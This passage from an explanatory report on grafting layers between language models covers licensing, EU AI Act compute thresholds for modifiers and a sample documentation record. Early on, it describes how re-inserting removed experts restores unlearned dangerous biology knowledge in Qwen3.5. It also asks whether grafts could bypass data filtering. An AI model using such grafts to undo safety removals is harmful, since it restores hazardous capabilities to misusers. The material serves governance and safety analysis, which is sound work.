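Putting the removed experts back is a kind of graft, and it restored nearly all of the missing knowledge in Qwen3.5 without further training. A host model that has lost dangerous knowledge can evidently use it again once someone adds weights that contain it. The removed experts are a small part of the model, with eight per layer compared with 256 original ones. A developer who uses this method has to protect them as carefully as the full model, because a leak could let others restore the dangerous knowledge.

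It is an open question whether a block from an ordinary unfiltered sibling would do the same. The experts fit because Jin and colleagues made them from the same model and trained them inside it. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained separately from the start, so their hidden states may not match. The knowledge may also be spread over more layers than a block contains. But the filtered models could use dangerous facts from a prompt, so they might also be able to use facts supplied by a block.

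O'Brien and colleagues tested attacks through prompts, changes to hidden states and further training, but not grafts. Until someone tests grafts, a developer shouldn't assume that filtering the training data would protect a model against them. But anyone who has a sibling model trained on unfiltered data already has a model with the dangerous knowledge, so the graft would matter most if the filtered host were much better than the sibling at using that knowledge.

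### Combining the licences of donor and host

A grafted model contains weights from two models, so its publisher generally has to meet the conditions of both licences. If the donor's licence forbids commercial use, that restriction applies even if the host's licence is permissive. If the licences conflict, the publisher needs permission from at least one of the developers.

Suppose a builder copies layers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B into Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. DeepSeek released the donor model under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and licence text. But DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further, and according to its model card, that base model came with the Llama 3.1 Community License. Under that licence, anyone who distributes a derived model must include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and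 put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. The licence also bans certain uses and requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out to ask Meta for a separate licence.

In this pair, the host brings Meta's conditions anyway. If a builder put the same donor layers into a host that really was free of those conditions, both models would be labelled "MIT" and the conditions would be easier to miss. A builder should therefore trace each model's licences back to its original base. This can be hard. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets and concluded that the field needs better licence management and better support for documentation.

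A licence for the weights also doesn't settle whether they contain personal data or copies of protected works, which regulators and courts decide separately.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has to document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider is usually whoever develops the model and puts it on the market under their own name.

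The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when these duties pass to someone who modifies a model. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for this is

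$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or a third of $10^{25}$ for models classed as posing systemic risk. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider also has to notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties.

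This rule still appears to apply in early December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the amendments that took effect in July 2026 and mentions no change for modifiers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third test. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

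### The compute test for a graft

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. Lasbordes and colleagues trained each of their language versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10 billion tokens, and Qwen's developers report pre-training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. This gives

$$C_{\text{modification}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{10} = 4.8 \times 10^{20}$$

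$$C_{\text{original}} \approx 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{24}$$

The ratio is about 1 to 3,600, far below one third. Counting the training of both the French model and its English donor would raise it only to 1 to 1,800. A modifier would have to train the whole model on 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Even a modifier who knew nothing about Qwen3's training, and so had to use the fallback threshold of a third of $10^{23}$, would reach only 1.4 percent of it.

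Copying layers takes no training, so training compute is a poor measure of how much a graft changes a model. When Jin and colleagues put the dangerous experts back into Qwen3.5, its WMDP-Bio score rose by 48 points with no added training compute. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the underlying question is whether the model's capabilities or risks have changed significantly. Someone who publishes a graft with a dangerous new ability shouldn't rely on its low training compute for protection.

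The section on modifiers in the European Commission's guidelines also assumes that modifying a model typically means training it on more data. It does not mention copied layers or explain whether a donor's earlier training counts as part of the modification. This omission makes no difference for a lightly fine-tuned donor, but if the donor was built separately with as much pre-training as the host, counting all of that training would give a ratio of about 1, three times the threshold.

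### Who has to document the donor's data

Suppose a rail company trains a block on private maintenance reports, and a software company grafts it into a public model and sells the result in the EU. The public model's developer has to summarise that model's training content, but knows nothing about the reports. The software company uses far less compute than the threshold, so it probably has no provider's duties for the model. Even if it exceeded the threshold, it would have to describe only the data used for its modification, and it is unclear whether that includes the reports the rail company used earlier.

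The rail company may have no such duty either. A block that can't produce text without other layers hardly fits the definition of a general-purpose model, and training it probably took very little compute. These rules may therefore not require anyone to describe the reports, although data protection and copyright law still apply.

The gap is smaller if the donor is a complete general-purpose model on the EU market, because its provider must publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of the other documentation duties, but their providers must still publish this summary and have a copyright policy. According to the European Commission, a licence doesn't count as open source if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The Llama 3.1 licence has such a condition, so the exemption probably doesn't cover a grafted model that inherits it.

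The software company can use the contract to require a written description of the training data from the rail company, and refuse the block without one.

### A sample record for a grafted model

An auditor could answer most of their questions from a short record published with the model. The example below describes an invented graft by that software company. The last column shows the closest place on Hugging Face to put the same information.

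| Item | Example entry | Nearest place on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Harbour-8B-Instruct, version 3; SHA-256 hash 41c9… | `base_model`, by name |
| Donor | Harbour-8B-Rail, step 20,000; SHA-256 hash b07e…; same base model as the host | `base_model`, by name |
| Layers copied | Donor layers 13–18, with all normalisation weights | Free text |
| Position | Replaced host layers 13–18; no stitching layers | Free text |
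| Donor's training data | 60,000 private maintenance reports, 2015–2024, with names removed; description supplied by the rail company | `datasets` and the training data section |
| Repair data | 20 million tokens of public web text; layers 12–19 trained | `datasets` and the training data section |
| Licences | Host: Apache 2.0. Donor: written permission to modify and redistribute. Both traced back to the base model | `license` |
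| Finished file | safetensors; SHA-256 hash e65a… | Free text |
| Target skill | 1,200 new fault reports: 96 answers fixed, 60 broken; gain of 3.0 points, standard error 1.0 | Evaluation section |
| Safeguards | Refused 279 of 300 harmful requests (host: 291) and 9 of 250 harmless ones (host: 6) | Evaluation section |
| Data leakage | 4 of 10,000 donor reports extracted (host without the block: 1) | Free text |
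| Known failures | Gives more harmful answers than the host; switches to English in long German answers | Limitations section |
| Not tested | Backdoors with unknown triggers; conversations longer than 20 turns | Free text |

The record should describe the finished graft, so the maker has to update it after any further averaging or training.

Hugging Face asks for much less. Its *Building a model card* recommends a model card, the page that describes a model, but doesn't require one. Its *Model Cards* explains that `base_model` can list several models, so a builder can name both host and donor. The four types of relationship in its *Hub documentation* are adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. A graft would have to go under "merge", which doesn't distinguish copied layers from averaged ones or show which model was the host.

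Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* suggests describing the training data in one or two sentences, ideally with a link to a fuller description of the dataset. A maker can put everything else in free text, but other people's software can't reliably search it. Standard fields for hashes and layer numbers would make it much easier to find every declared graft that contains layers from a faulty donor.
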